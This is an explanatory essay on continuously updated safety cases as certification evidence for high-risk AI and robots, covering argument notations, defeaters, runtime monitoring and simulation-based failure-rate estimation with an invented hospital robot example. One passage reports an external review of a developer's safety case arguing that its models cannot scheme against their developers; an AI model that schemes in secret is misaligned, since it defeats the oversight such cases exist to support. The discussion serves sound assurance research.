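# Continuously Updated Safety Cases as Certification Evidence for High-Risk AI

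## Safety cases, certification and systems that keep changing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British regulators have long required safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft. In a continuously updated safety case, also called a dynamic safety case, the claims are rechecked and revised as the system, its surroundings or the evidence change. Engineers first developed the idea using an aviation example and now propose it for robots, self-driving cars and other machines with learned components. A regulator can read a finished safety case and decide whether to certify the product, but it is much less clear what the regulator should do with a case that keeps changing.

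### Claims, argument and evidence

A widely used definition from a British defence standard, repeated for Britain's military aircraft in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, describes a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one environment. Such a case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. If someone lends a neighbour a stepladder to paint a ceiling, the claim is that the ladder will hold the neighbour safely during that job. The evidence is a label rating the ladder for 150 kg, the neighbour's weight of 80 kg, a check of the hinges that morning, and a level floor. The argument is that 80 kg plus a paint pot is far below the rating, sound hinges mean that this is still the ladder the manufacturer tested, and a ladder on a level floor is unlikely to tip. If the neighbour then uses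 the ladder on wet grass to clean the gutters, the label, the weight and the hinges are unchanged, but the claim no longer follows.

Tim Kelly, a York safety engineer whose work the manual draws on, holds that a safety case needs both evidence and an argument explaining how the evidence supports its claims. In practice people tend to leave out the argument. The Military Aviation Authority found that too many safety cases collected evidence without showing how the documents supported the claim. The manual also borrows a comparison from Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft, who likened a safety case to a legal case in which the system is not presumed innocent.

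A safety case is the whole body of argument and supporting material, while a safety case report summarises it at one moment. According to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the British defence ministry's online safety manual, officials can approve only the report, not the body of evidence itself. So even in a field that expects safety cases to keep changing, approval applies to a summary from one point in time.

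### What certification takes as evidence, and when

Certification is a formal statement, by someone with recognised authority to make it, that a product or an operator meets stated requirements. Usually nobody may sell or use the product without it. Certification takes four main forms.

| Form | Who decides | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval | A public authority, about a product design | Technical documents and tests on sample products | Before the first sale, and again when the maker changes the design materially |
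| Self-certification | The maker | The maker's own tests and analyses, which the authority can demand later | Before sale; the authority checks afterwards |
| Third-party conformity assessment | An independent body that the state has designated | Technical documents and audits of the maker's quality system | Before sale, with surveillance audits later |
| Licensing | A public authority, about an operator and an activity | A safety case, and the operator's arrangements for keeping it adequate | Before each phase and throughout operation |

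Certification can differ widely even for one product, such as cars. In the European Union, an authority approves the vehicle type before anyone can buy it. UN Regulation No. 185, for automated vehicles, brings a safety case into type approval. In the United States, the manufacturer declares that its cars meet the federal safety standards, and the government can test them afterwards and order a recall. For most medical devices that carry more than a low risk, third-party organisations known as notified bodies carry out an assessment before the devices reach the European market.

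Licensing comes closest to accepting a safety case that changes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, attaches 36 standard conditions to every site licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. Condition 14, as ONR explains it, requires a licensee to have arrangements for producing safety cases in any phase of a plant's life, and condition 23 requires an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety. A comprehensive review takes place every ten years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the energy company EDF revised the safety case and set new operating limits at two of its plants, where the graphite in the reactor cores was cracking with age. ONR accepted the revision on condition that EDF also changed its inspection and monitoring.

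So a regulator can accept a revised safety case on condition that monitoring continues. But graphite ages over decades and the cracking was expected, whereas a maker can replace a robot's software overnight. Even at graphite's pace, keeping safety cases usable has been hard. In *nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the regulator, ONR, announced that it had replaced two guides for its inspectors with one, hoping to turn safety cases back into practical operating documents.

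### Machines that act, and the conditions they act in

Embodied AI is AI that acts in the physical world through a machine. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, gives self-driving cars, collaborative factory robots and robots that assist patients as examples. Errors in these systems can have direct physical effects, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has physical effects only if somebody acts on it.

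High-risk AI is AI whose failure can seriously harm people. EU law defines it more narrowly. The AI Act of 2024 applies the term to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and to AI for a list of uses that includes recruitment and critical infrastructure. High-risk AI overlaps only partly with AI that has a physical body. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk in EU law but has no body, while a robot vacuum cleaner has a body but is unlikely to seriously harm anyone.

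Any safety claim about an AI system holds only within its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a very specific one, in which a learned system steers an aircraft along the runway centreline at 25 knots, at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet surface, with no crosswind. A safety argument that holds in those conditions may fail at noon in strong wind.

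A hypothetical fleet of 200 hospital delivery robots uses a learned navigation policy, meaning steering software produced by training on data. Each robot works 10 hours a day and meets 10 people an hour. The maker claims that injurious contacts occur at most once per 100,000 operating hours. The fleet logs 2,000 hours a day, so the claim allows about one injury every 50 days, or one per million encounters.

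### Why one approval is not enough

A software update can make safety evidence out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down when the radiation dose passes one threshold and halts when the dose passes a higher one. The researchers verify it with model checking, which examines every state a mathematical model of the robot can reach and is about as thorough as pre-deployment evidence gets. If an update raised the lower threshold, the proofs would still hold for the old model, but they would not cover the updated robot. The researchers built software that regenerates part of the safety argument when the model changes, though engineers still link some of the results by hand, and the stages for operation and later updates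 have been designed but not built.

Learned components raise a different problem, because nobody can fully specify what they should do. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, asks how one would specify making a cup of tea for a domestic robot. Developers rely instead on examples and an average score. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested a detector for the traffic cones around roadworks, and it missed 106 of 2,440 cones, a detection rate of 95.66%. They added uncertainty to this figure because even a large test set can be a poor sample of real roads. In one simulated scene, the detector then missed several cones together, probably because of how they were placed. An average does not show whether misses are clustered, which matters because a driver assistance system can probably tolerate one missed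 cone more easily than a missed row.

A system's surroundings and the way people use it also change. The taxiing aircraft depends on painted markings, which wear away or disappear under dirt. Denney and Pai also describe a less obvious change, which they call practical drift. On a dry runway in clear weather, an airport wants aircraft to leave the runway sooner, so operators let the aircraft stray a little further from the centreline or wait longer before switching the automation off. The aircraft is then entering states that the approved safety case ruled out, but nobody treats them as violations because there has been no accident. Denney and Pai compare this to driving with the traffic above the speed limit, which usually goes fine but is still riskier.

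Some failures are too rare to show up before deployment. If a failure has probability $p$ per operation, the chance of $n$ operations without one is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ reaches about 3. Denney and Pai's example has a target of one runway excursion per million taxi operations, so showing by testing alone that the system meets it, with 95% confidence, takes about three million taxi operations without an excursion. The invented robots need 300,000 hours without an injury. Ten prototypes would take 3,000 days to collect them, more than eight years. The full fleet would take 150 days, but by then the robots would already be approved and working among patients. The hours can be added up only if the navigation policy stays the same throughout, so a maker who retrains it every three months never finishes, unless there is a good argument for carrying the old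 hours over to the new version.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, concludes that certification based only on a pre-deployment snapshot is "poorly matched" to systems like these. In their slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) explain that, in the older practice, engineers were not supposed to update a safety argument often, because an argument that needed correcting after the system went into operation must have been invalid to begin with. This seems right for a pressure valve, and a regulator who saw its argument rewritten every month would have reason to doubt the original approval. For the robots, a revision may mean that the maker made a mistake, that the software is new, or that the hospital has changed. The regulator has to know which, since only a mistake casts doubt on the original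 approval.

### From through-life cases to dynamic ones

The duty to keep a safety case current is much older than machine-learned software. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965, and describes the safety case as a document that engineers develop from the start of design until the system is retired. After the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry called for "a continuing dialogue between the operator and a regulatory body". British railway regulations of 1994 required a revision whenever any part of the case would otherwise become inaccurate. The defence ministry's guidance lists reasons for revising a safety case, including a new operating environment, information from accidents, and use beyond the design life. Under the guidance, engineers should also keep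 trying to refute their own argument for as long as the system is in use.

In the late 1990s, Kelly and McDermid observed in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that many safety engineers were struggling to keep safety cases up to date. The literature review *Safety Case Maintenance* found that standards recommend a process for doing this but give no specific guidelines, and that companies still do the work by hand, at high cost and with errors. Feakins and colleagues think the idea of maintaining a safety case throughout a system's life is being lost again in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, where developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release.

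Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, coined the term "dynamic safety case". (Denney and Pai work at NASA's Ames Research Center, Habli at the University of York.) What they added to the through-life tradition was a mechanism: a link from monitoring data to specific changes in the argument. Habli's slides on the paper give the aim as continuously computing confidence in the safety of ongoing operations and updating the reasoning before something goes wrong. The work runs in a cycle of four steps:

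- Identify the places where the argument is uncertain, and tie each to something measurable, such as traffic density.
- Monitor those quantities while the system operates.
- Analyse the data, and revise the confidence in the claims that depend on them.
- Respond by changing the system, the argument or both, according to rules agreed in advance.

The rules are the most novel part, I think it is fair to say of the whole proposal, and Habli gives two.

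One kind of rule removes a branch of the argument when monitoring shows that an assumption under it has failed, for instance that traffic density stays below some limit. The other creates an urgent task for an engineer when confidence in a claim drops below a threshold. In the invented fleet, a rule of the first kind could apply to the assumption of 10 encounters an hour. If the robots started to meet 25 people an hour, the rule would remove from the case all evidence that relied on the lower figure, until somebody replaced it.

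Nine years later, Denney and Pai identified a gap in this line of work, including their own. Monitoring can show which part of an argument has failed without showing how much the risk has changed, and sometimes part of an argument fails while the system remains as safe as before. Habli's slides also leave open how to choose which uncertainties to monitor. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea to robots that work beside people, reports that practical applications "remain scarce". None of the four steps is a decision by a regulator. Habli's diagram puts regulation and oversight around the cycle, as part of its setting.

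### Where fresh evidence comes from

A safety case that keeps changing needs a steady supply of evidence. Simulation stress tests, which simulate rare and difficult conditions, can supply some of it before an update is installed on any robot, as long as the simulator is close enough to reality for the purpose. Runtime monitors supply more while the robot works, by checking its behaviour and surroundings against the assumptions in the case. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating how well learned components perform, reports that such monitors typically show only whether the system has broken a constraint and do not estimate the probability of failure. Records of real use, such as injuries, near misses and repairs, are the most direct evidence but take the longest to collect.

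*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a pattern of continuous recertification, in which monitoring data can trigger a new safety evaluation. At a governance checkpoint, named people then decide on stated evidence whether to approve, restrict or stop the system. The injury count will seldom settle that decision. If the invented robots caused injuries at exactly the rate the maker claims, an average of one per 50 days, there would still be about a 26% chance of two or more in any given 50 days. Two injuries in 50 days could therefore mean that the claim is false or that the fleet was unlucky, and the people at the checkpoint have to decide what to do before the next 50 days are over.

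## How the argument is built so that it can be updated

When a system changes, engineers have to find every part of the safety case that the change affects. If the case is a long prose document, they have to reread all of it. Since the 1990s, many engineers have instead drawn the argument as a diagram, with lines connecting each claim to whatever supports it. They can then trace the effects of a change along the lines, if someone has recorded enough about each piece of evidence.

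### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the 1990s, according to *Ethical Assurance* (2021). In GSN, a claim is called a "goal". A "strategy" explains how several smaller goals together support a larger one, and a "solution" points to an item of evidence. Other boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes two features that help with updating. Engineers can mark a goal as undeveloped, so that the gap stays visible, and they can put the argument for each component in its own module.

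The claims-arguments-evidence form (CAE) has only the three parts in its name, the same ones as in the stepladder example. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim a little more strictly, as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. CAE differs from GSN mostly in vocabulary.

In both notations, a box traditionally just cites a test report, and somebody has to open the report to see whether it still supports the claim. Wei and colleagues build on a newer standard, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, which also lets engineers record the report's location, its file format and the rule it must satisfy, so that software can do part of the checking.

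### The argument for the hospital robots

The maker of the invented robots splits its claim, at most one injury per 100,000 operating hours or per million encounters, into four sub-claims, all of them invented too:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| At most one encounter in 10,000 ends in contact | 30,000 encounters in supervised trials without a contact; simulation stress tests | Corridors are at least 2 metres wide; the software and sensors are the ones in the trials |
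| At most one contact in 100 injures anyone | Impact tests on dummies at top speed, from every side | A separate limiter caps the speed; the bumper foam is sound |
| The robots work only in the conditions that the trials covered | A survey of each hospital; a map that keeps robots out of other areas | Robots meet 10 people an hour on average; the layout stays the same |
| Every robot runs the software that the maker tested | An automatic check of the installed files | The maker's record of the tested version is correct |

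Multiplying the rates in the first two sub-claims gives one injury per million encounters. Splitting the claim this way shortens testing. Ten prototypes have 1,000 encounters a day between them, so they need 30 days to collect 30,000 contact-free encounters, whereas testing the injury rate directly would take them more than eight years. However, the top claim now depends on the impact tests and on the multiplication, and either could be wrong even if the trials went perfectly.

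### An update, step by step

Suppose the maker retrains the navigation policy, replacing version 3 with version 4. Abeywickrama and colleagues, who studied the nuclear inspection robot, have designed a procedure for such changes, though they have not yet built it. Applied to the hospital robots, it would run roughly like this:

1. An engineer registers the change and lists what differs, in this case only the policy.
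2. Software follows the links and lists all evidence that the maker collected on version 3. This includes the trials, the stress tests and the check of installed files.
3. The engineer marks each sub-claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. The one about contacts is now invalid, and so is the one about installed software. The one about conditions is uncertain, because the new policy might prefer busier corridors. The one about injuries looks valid at first, since the bumper and the limiter are the same, but the new policy might bump into different people, so it is uncertain as well.
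4. The team plans new evidence, weighing how much each item costs against how much safety depends on it. The stress tests take a few days, so they come before the 30 days of trials.
5. When every sub-claim is valid again, the maker issues version 4 of the safety case along with version 4 of the policy. Until then the fleet runs the old policy under the old case. The maker keeps the old case, because anyone investigating an earlier accident will need it.

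An observation from the field is harder to handle, because the maker cannot postpone it. If the robots in one hospital begin to meet 25 people an hour, one injury per million encounters amounts to 2.5 injuries per 100,000 hours. The top claim is then false for that hospital, although the sub-claims about contact and injury both still hold. The maker could restrict the robots to quieter hours, or show that at most one encounter in 25,000 ends in contact. In the meantime, somebody has to decide whether the robots keep working.

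This works only if each item of evidence is recorded with the system version it came from, the conditions under which it is valid, an owner and an expiry date. If the conditions include a corridor width, an engineer can see that a row of beds parked along the wall matters. The owner has to act when a link breaks. The expiry date covers slow changes that happen without a distinct event. Bumper foam hardens with age, for instance, so the impact tests might lapse after two years even if nobody has touched the robots.

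The links also need enough detail to show which changes affect which evidence. If the impact tests refer only to "the robot", any software update will make them look out of date, and the maker will either repeat them unnecessarily or learn to ignore the warnings. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that existing methods for tracing changes tend to be too pessimistic.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

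A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step that connects them. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) made the search for defeaters central to building a safety case. It distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that contradicts a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which leave the claim without enough support. A video of a robot repeatedly hitting people would rebut the claim about contacts, while discovering that the trials took place at night in empty corridors would undercut it.

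Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether evidence can tell a claim from its negation. One measure they describe compares $p$, the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with $q$, the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The resulting weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. In the invented robot example, suppose a safe policy touches someone once in 20,000 encounters and an unsafe one once in 5,000. A run of 3,000 encounters without a contact has an 86% chance with the safe policy and a 55% chance with the unsafe one, so its weight is 0.22. For 30,000 encounters, the chances are 22% and 0.25%, and the weight is 0.98. In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough labels such as low, medium and high to numbers, but they still ask how well the evidence distinguishes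 a true claim from a false one.

In their main example, engineers have thoroughly validated a test oracle, which is a way of judging whether a test's outcome is correct, on the previous version of a system. The requirements have since changed a little, and the old validation would look the same whether or not the oracle is sound for the changed ones. It therefore provides no evidence that the oracle is sound for them, unless the engineers can show something about how the oracle or the requirements are built that connects the two versions. Similarly, a clean record for version 3 of the robots supports version 4 only to the extent that the maker can explain why the retrained policy should behave like the old one.

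Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Most steps in existing safety cases don't meet this standard. Whatever is missing then has to appear as a side claim with its own evidence or, early in development, as a placeholder.

The multiplication in the robots' argument shows why this is useful. Suppose one person in ten in the corridors uses crutches or a walking frame, and a bump injures one in ten of them and no one else. Averaged over everyone, one contact in 100 causes an injury, as the impact tests suggest. But the navigation policy may be worst at recognising people with crutches or walking frames. If nearly all its contacts are with them, about one contact in ten causes an injury, and injuries happen about ten times as often as the maker claims. To make the step deductive, the maker has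 to add a side claim that the robots bump into all kinds of people in proportion to how often they meet them, which an engineer would probably doubt on having to write it down.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case good enough when its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, a criterion they call indefeasibility. Small doubts may remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them. An approved case can therefore become unfinished again when a new doubt arises, until someone addresses it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a separate category, contextual doubt, for conditions outside the developer's control, and suggests monitoring the case in operation as one way to manage such doubt.

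The search for doubts is weakened because the people doing it usually want the system approved. *Assurance 2.0* proposes that a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that outside reviewers form their own view of the remaining risk before they read the developer's. It reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot scheme, that is, work secretly against their developers. DeepMind had listed important defeaters itself but maintained that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers are stricter and hold that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unmitigated.

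Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. A card lists the claim affected, version, date, status, reviewers' expertise, the event that would trigger the problem, the mitigation and the remaining risk. Their example is a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument relied on the sensors backing each other up, but in glare or partial cloud they gave conflicting readings, and the drone switched back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. Limits on where the camera points reduce the problem, but not every drone model has them, so the card's status is still "open".

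The cards should help most when the people maintaining a case are not the people who wrote it. The evidence so far is two worked examples by the format's inventors. Many of the published defeaters that Gohar and colleagues looked at amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a maker fills the record with trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones.

### Two implementations

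Abeywickrama and colleagues checked two mathematical models of their nuclear inspection robot. They used a tool called FDR4 to show that the component that takes over when radiation rises cannot get stuck and always responds to the same inputs in the same way. They also specified checks on the order of the patrol points, the speed at each radiation level, and the rule that the robot ignores its operator's commands in the two hazard modes. They used a second tool, PRISM, to calculate probabilities. Their model has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each of four moves, so the chance per patrol is at most about 4%. The calculation is exact, but the 1% is an illustrative input, not a measurement.

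Their plugin turns the PRISM results into a GSN argument. Whenever an engineer saves the file listing the properties to check, the plugin reruns PRISM and writes out one overall goal, with a sub-goal and a result for each property. This avoids the errors engineers can make when copying results by hand. Changing the robot model doesn't trigger an update, so an engineer who changed only the model would have to remember to save the property list again. Engineers also add the notes about costs and monitoring by hand. The robot has no learned components, and adding them is future work.

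ACCESS, the method of Wei and colleagues, covers more kinds of evidence. Their main example is an underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. One claim about its obstacle sensor depends on a spreadsheet of component failure rates. The safety case stores a rule that reads the spreadsheet and calculates what share of the failures in safety-related parts cannot lead directly to danger. The rule passes if the share is above 90%, and the published figures give 93.4%. If the memory's error correction turned out to catch 90% of faults instead of 99%, the share would fall to 86.4%, and the next evaluation would flag the claim.

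During operation, a program re-evaluates selected claims every 50 milliseconds. For the obstacle sensor, it checks that six readings fall within fixed ranges, such as 0 to 10 metres below the surface for an obstacle's depth. If a reading is out of range, that part of the safety case becomes invalid, and the vehicle can respond by stopping. The program itself never takes control of the vehicle. Wei and colleagues ran it on simulated data because the vehicle was not ready for operational trials. The check is weaker than the claim it supports. A sensor that placed every obstacle 3 metres too far away would pass as long as its readings stayed in range, so the vehicle could hit the wall of the pond while its safety case was still valid.

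The researchers also timed three engineers as each built a safety case for the same power supply. It took 505 minutes by hand, 262 with general modelling tools and 87 with the ACCESS software. For a navigation unit, the times were 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes. The manual times would have been longer if that engineer had also done the runtime steps. Because only one person used each method, differences between the engineers may account for some of the gap, but a five- to tenfold difference between manual work and ACCESS is hard to explain that way. The savings were largest in the steps that check evidence, which an update has to repeat.

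### Kinds of evidence and the limits of scale

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence in AI safety cases into seven categories. The categories can overlap, and each needs a different check when something changes:

| Category | Invented example for the robots | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Supervised trials in hospitals | Do the trials represent real use, and can others repeat them? |
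| Comparative | Contact rates of the old and new policies | Did both face the same conditions? |
| Model-based | Injury risk calculated from simulated encounters | Are the assumptions stated, and do real data support them? |
| Expert-derived | Nurses and engineers list likely accidents | Is the expertise varied, and the uncertainty explicit? |
| Formal methods | A proof that the limiter overrides the policy | Does the proved model match the installed software? |
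| Operational and field data | Logs and injury reports | Are they recent and authentic, and from which version? |
| Mechanistic | Analysis of which sensor inputs make the policy stop | Does the explanation match the observed behaviour? |

They also offer a template for updates. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after the update, supported in part by evidence that the new version shows no statistically significant decline from the old one. This is a weak test for rare events. If the old policy touched someone once in 10,000 encounters and the new one twice, 30,000 encounters with each would produce about three contacts and six. That difference could easily be chance, so a policy twice as dangerous would pass. The maker would do better to set in advance how much worse the new version may be, and to require evidence that it is within this margin. Even then, if each monthly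 version is 5% worse than the last, the system will be about 80% worse after a year, so each version should be compared with a fixed baseline.

At most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed connect claims to monitoring during operation, for instance through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Lee and colleagues expect scale to be a serious obstacle. Operational data arrive faster than people can review them, revising an argument automatically takes a lot of computation, and there are no common standards for the tools. The 200 invented robots alone would produce records of 20,000 encounters a day. Tests of the ACCESS software give some idea of the computation needed. It evaluated the largest real set of models, with 5,689 elements, in 4.1 seconds. A set a thousand times larger took 48 seconds, and the software ran out of memory on the next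 size up. The safety case of a single robot should easily fit in memory, but an evaluation that takes seconds cannot run every 50 milliseconds, so the maker would have to choose which claims to check that often.

### What software can check

Software can check that every link leads to a file, that the file belongs to the current version, that nothing has expired, that numbers are within their thresholds and that proofs are valid. It can also find claims without support. Wei and colleagues translate the whole argument into the proof assistant Isabelle, partly to allow such checks. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) leaves the evidence, the assumptions and the reasons given for each step to human judgement. So people must decide whether the list of hazards is complete, whether the assumptions are realistic and whether a team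 was right to dismiss a defeater.

People also have to check that a formula means the same as the claim it stands for. One property in the nuclear robot's PRISM model is meant to check that a warning level of radiation always puts the robot into its slower caution mode. The formula that Abeywickrama and colleagues print instead requires that on every patrol the robot will at some point be in caution mode while reading a warning level. In their model there is an 8% chance of a warning reading at each of the four moves, so more than 70% of patrols have none. A robot that always slowed down when it should would therefore fail this check. PRISM can evaluate the formula correctly without detecting that it differs from the claim.

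## Simulation stress tests and the trust a simulator deserves

The maker of the hypothetical hospital robots cites simulation stress tests as evidence that the robots rarely bump into people. Engineers use such tests to find situations in which a robot hurts someone and to estimate how often that would happen in normal use. Because the same simulator can do both, people easily mistake a count of discovered failures for a failure rate.

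### Searching for failures

In a search, an algorithm picks the conditions of each simulated run based on how close earlier runs came to an accident. If a visitor stepping out from behind a linen trolley passes within 20 cm of the robot, the next run might have the visitor step out half a second later. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* that such searches commonly use optimisation or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and usually cover only a limited part of the conditions that cause failures.

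An unconstrained search tends to produce accidents that would never happen, such as six visitors running at the robot from all sides. Adaptive stress testing reduces this problem. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a system that warns pilots about approaching aircraft. Their algorithm controlled the simulated disturbances, gaining points for a near collision and losing points for every improbable disturbance, so it tended towards the most likely way for the system to fail. The probability of that one sequence of events is not the failure rate, because many other sequences may also end in a collision.

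Suppose a search through 5,000 simulated encounters produces 400 injuries. That 8% injury rate depends on the search algorithm as much as on the robot, and a better algorithm would find more injuries with the same robot. If the maker fixed half the problems and improved the algorithm at the same time, the count might go up even though the robot had become safer. A search that finds no injuries is also hard to interpret, because the algorithm may have concentrated on the wrong conditions.

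Search results belong in the safety case mainly as defeaters. If the simulator is right, one simulated run in which the robot keeps driving after hitting someone refutes a claim that this never happens. One such run may not refute a claim about how often it happens, but engineers then have to find out how often those conditions arise in real hospitals.

### How many runs a rate takes

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw encounters at random, in the proportions in which they occur in real use, and count the failures. With $n$ runs and a failure probability $p$, the standard error of the estimate, relative to $p$ itself, is

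$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, the accuracy depends on how many failures the runs produce. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures.

At the robots' limit of one injury per million encounters, $p = 10^{-6}$, so estimating the rate to within 10% takes about $10^8$ runs. If each simulated encounter needs 10 seconds of computing, that would take one machine almost 32 years and 1,000 machines 12 days. Showing only that the rate is below the limit, with 95% confidence, takes three million injury-free runs, the same number as in real corridors. The 1,000 machines could finish those in about eight hours. But a robot with half the allowed injury rate would have about a 78% chance of failing this test, because it would injure someone in at least one run.

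The numbers are much worse for cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, gives the best-known result, that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe.

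Their calculation assumes that nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. On *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objected that nobody would develop a vehicle without reasons to think it safe, and that the better question is how much the miles add to those reasons. The answer depends on how strong the reasons are before the miles are driven, and simulation is one way to obtain them.

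### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. Dietrich and colleagues write the estimate as

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\theta_i)\,\ell(\theta_i),\qquad w(\theta)=\frac{\mu_n(\theta)}{\mu_p(\theta)}$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the conditions of run $i$, and $\ell$ is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ is the probability of those conditions in real use, $\mu_n$, divided by their probability in the test, $\mu_p$. If the test makes a condition 100 times as common as it really is, each failure under that condition counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of occurring in the test. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank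 Mixture Proposals* (2025) also states this requirement.

Suppose the invented robots injure people only when someone with a walking frame comes round a blind corner. This happens in one encounter in 10,000 and leads to injury one time in 100, so the overall rate is one injury per million encounters. The maker simulates blind corners in half the runs and ordinary encounters in the other half. Each corner run has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. One run in 200 ends in injury, so 20,000 runs produce about 100 injuries, and the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is again one per million. The maker has reached an error of 10% with one five-thousandth of the runs needed if blind corners were simulated only as often as they occur.

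In a well-known use of this idea for cars, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at selected moments (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Most of a drive is uneventful and teaches the simulated drivers nothing, so the researchers removed those stretches from the training data. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, adding virtual traffic to what its software perceived. They reported that the method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

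### When the sampling misses something

The calculation for the robots goes wrong if they also cause a kind of injury that nobody searched for. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is with a running child, and the robot injures one in 500 of these children. This adds two injuries per million encounters, so the true total is three. The 10,000 ordinary runs have only about a 2% chance of including an injured child. So 98% of the time the maker will report about one injury per million, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is three times as high. The other 2% of the time, a single injured child has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 per million, more than 30 times too high.

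*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies harmful outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. If the test distribution gives too little probability to failures that matter in real use, the weights can grow so large that the estimate becomes unstable or collapses.

Dietrich and colleagues limit the weights by always drawing some of the runs from the ordinary distribution. If the share of targeted runs is $\alpha$, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2 when half the runs are ordinary. They can then prove an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with confidence $1-\beta$:

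$$p \;\le\; \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

$\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted outcomes, which is small when the targeted runs fall where the failures are. The test case was a simulated car that has to brake behind another car. The safe combinations of distance and speed were calculated assuming braking at 8 m/s², but in the tests the car braked at only 3 m/s². A statistical model learned where the safe region ended, and the tests concentrated there. The error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for plain sampling.

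For the robots, though, the last term of the formula is a problem. With 95% confidence and half the runs ordinary, it equals about 17 divided by the number of runs, so after 20,000 runs the proven limit is at least 860 injuries per million encounters. Getting the limit below one per million takes more than 17 million runs, several times the three million that plain sampling needs if no injury occurs. The guarantee needs this many because it has to allow for a kind of injury that nobody thought of, which only the ordinary runs can reveal. The 20,000 runs are enough only if the maker can also argue that the search found every important kind of injury. That argument becomes a side claim in the safety case, and engineers have to judge whether it is true.

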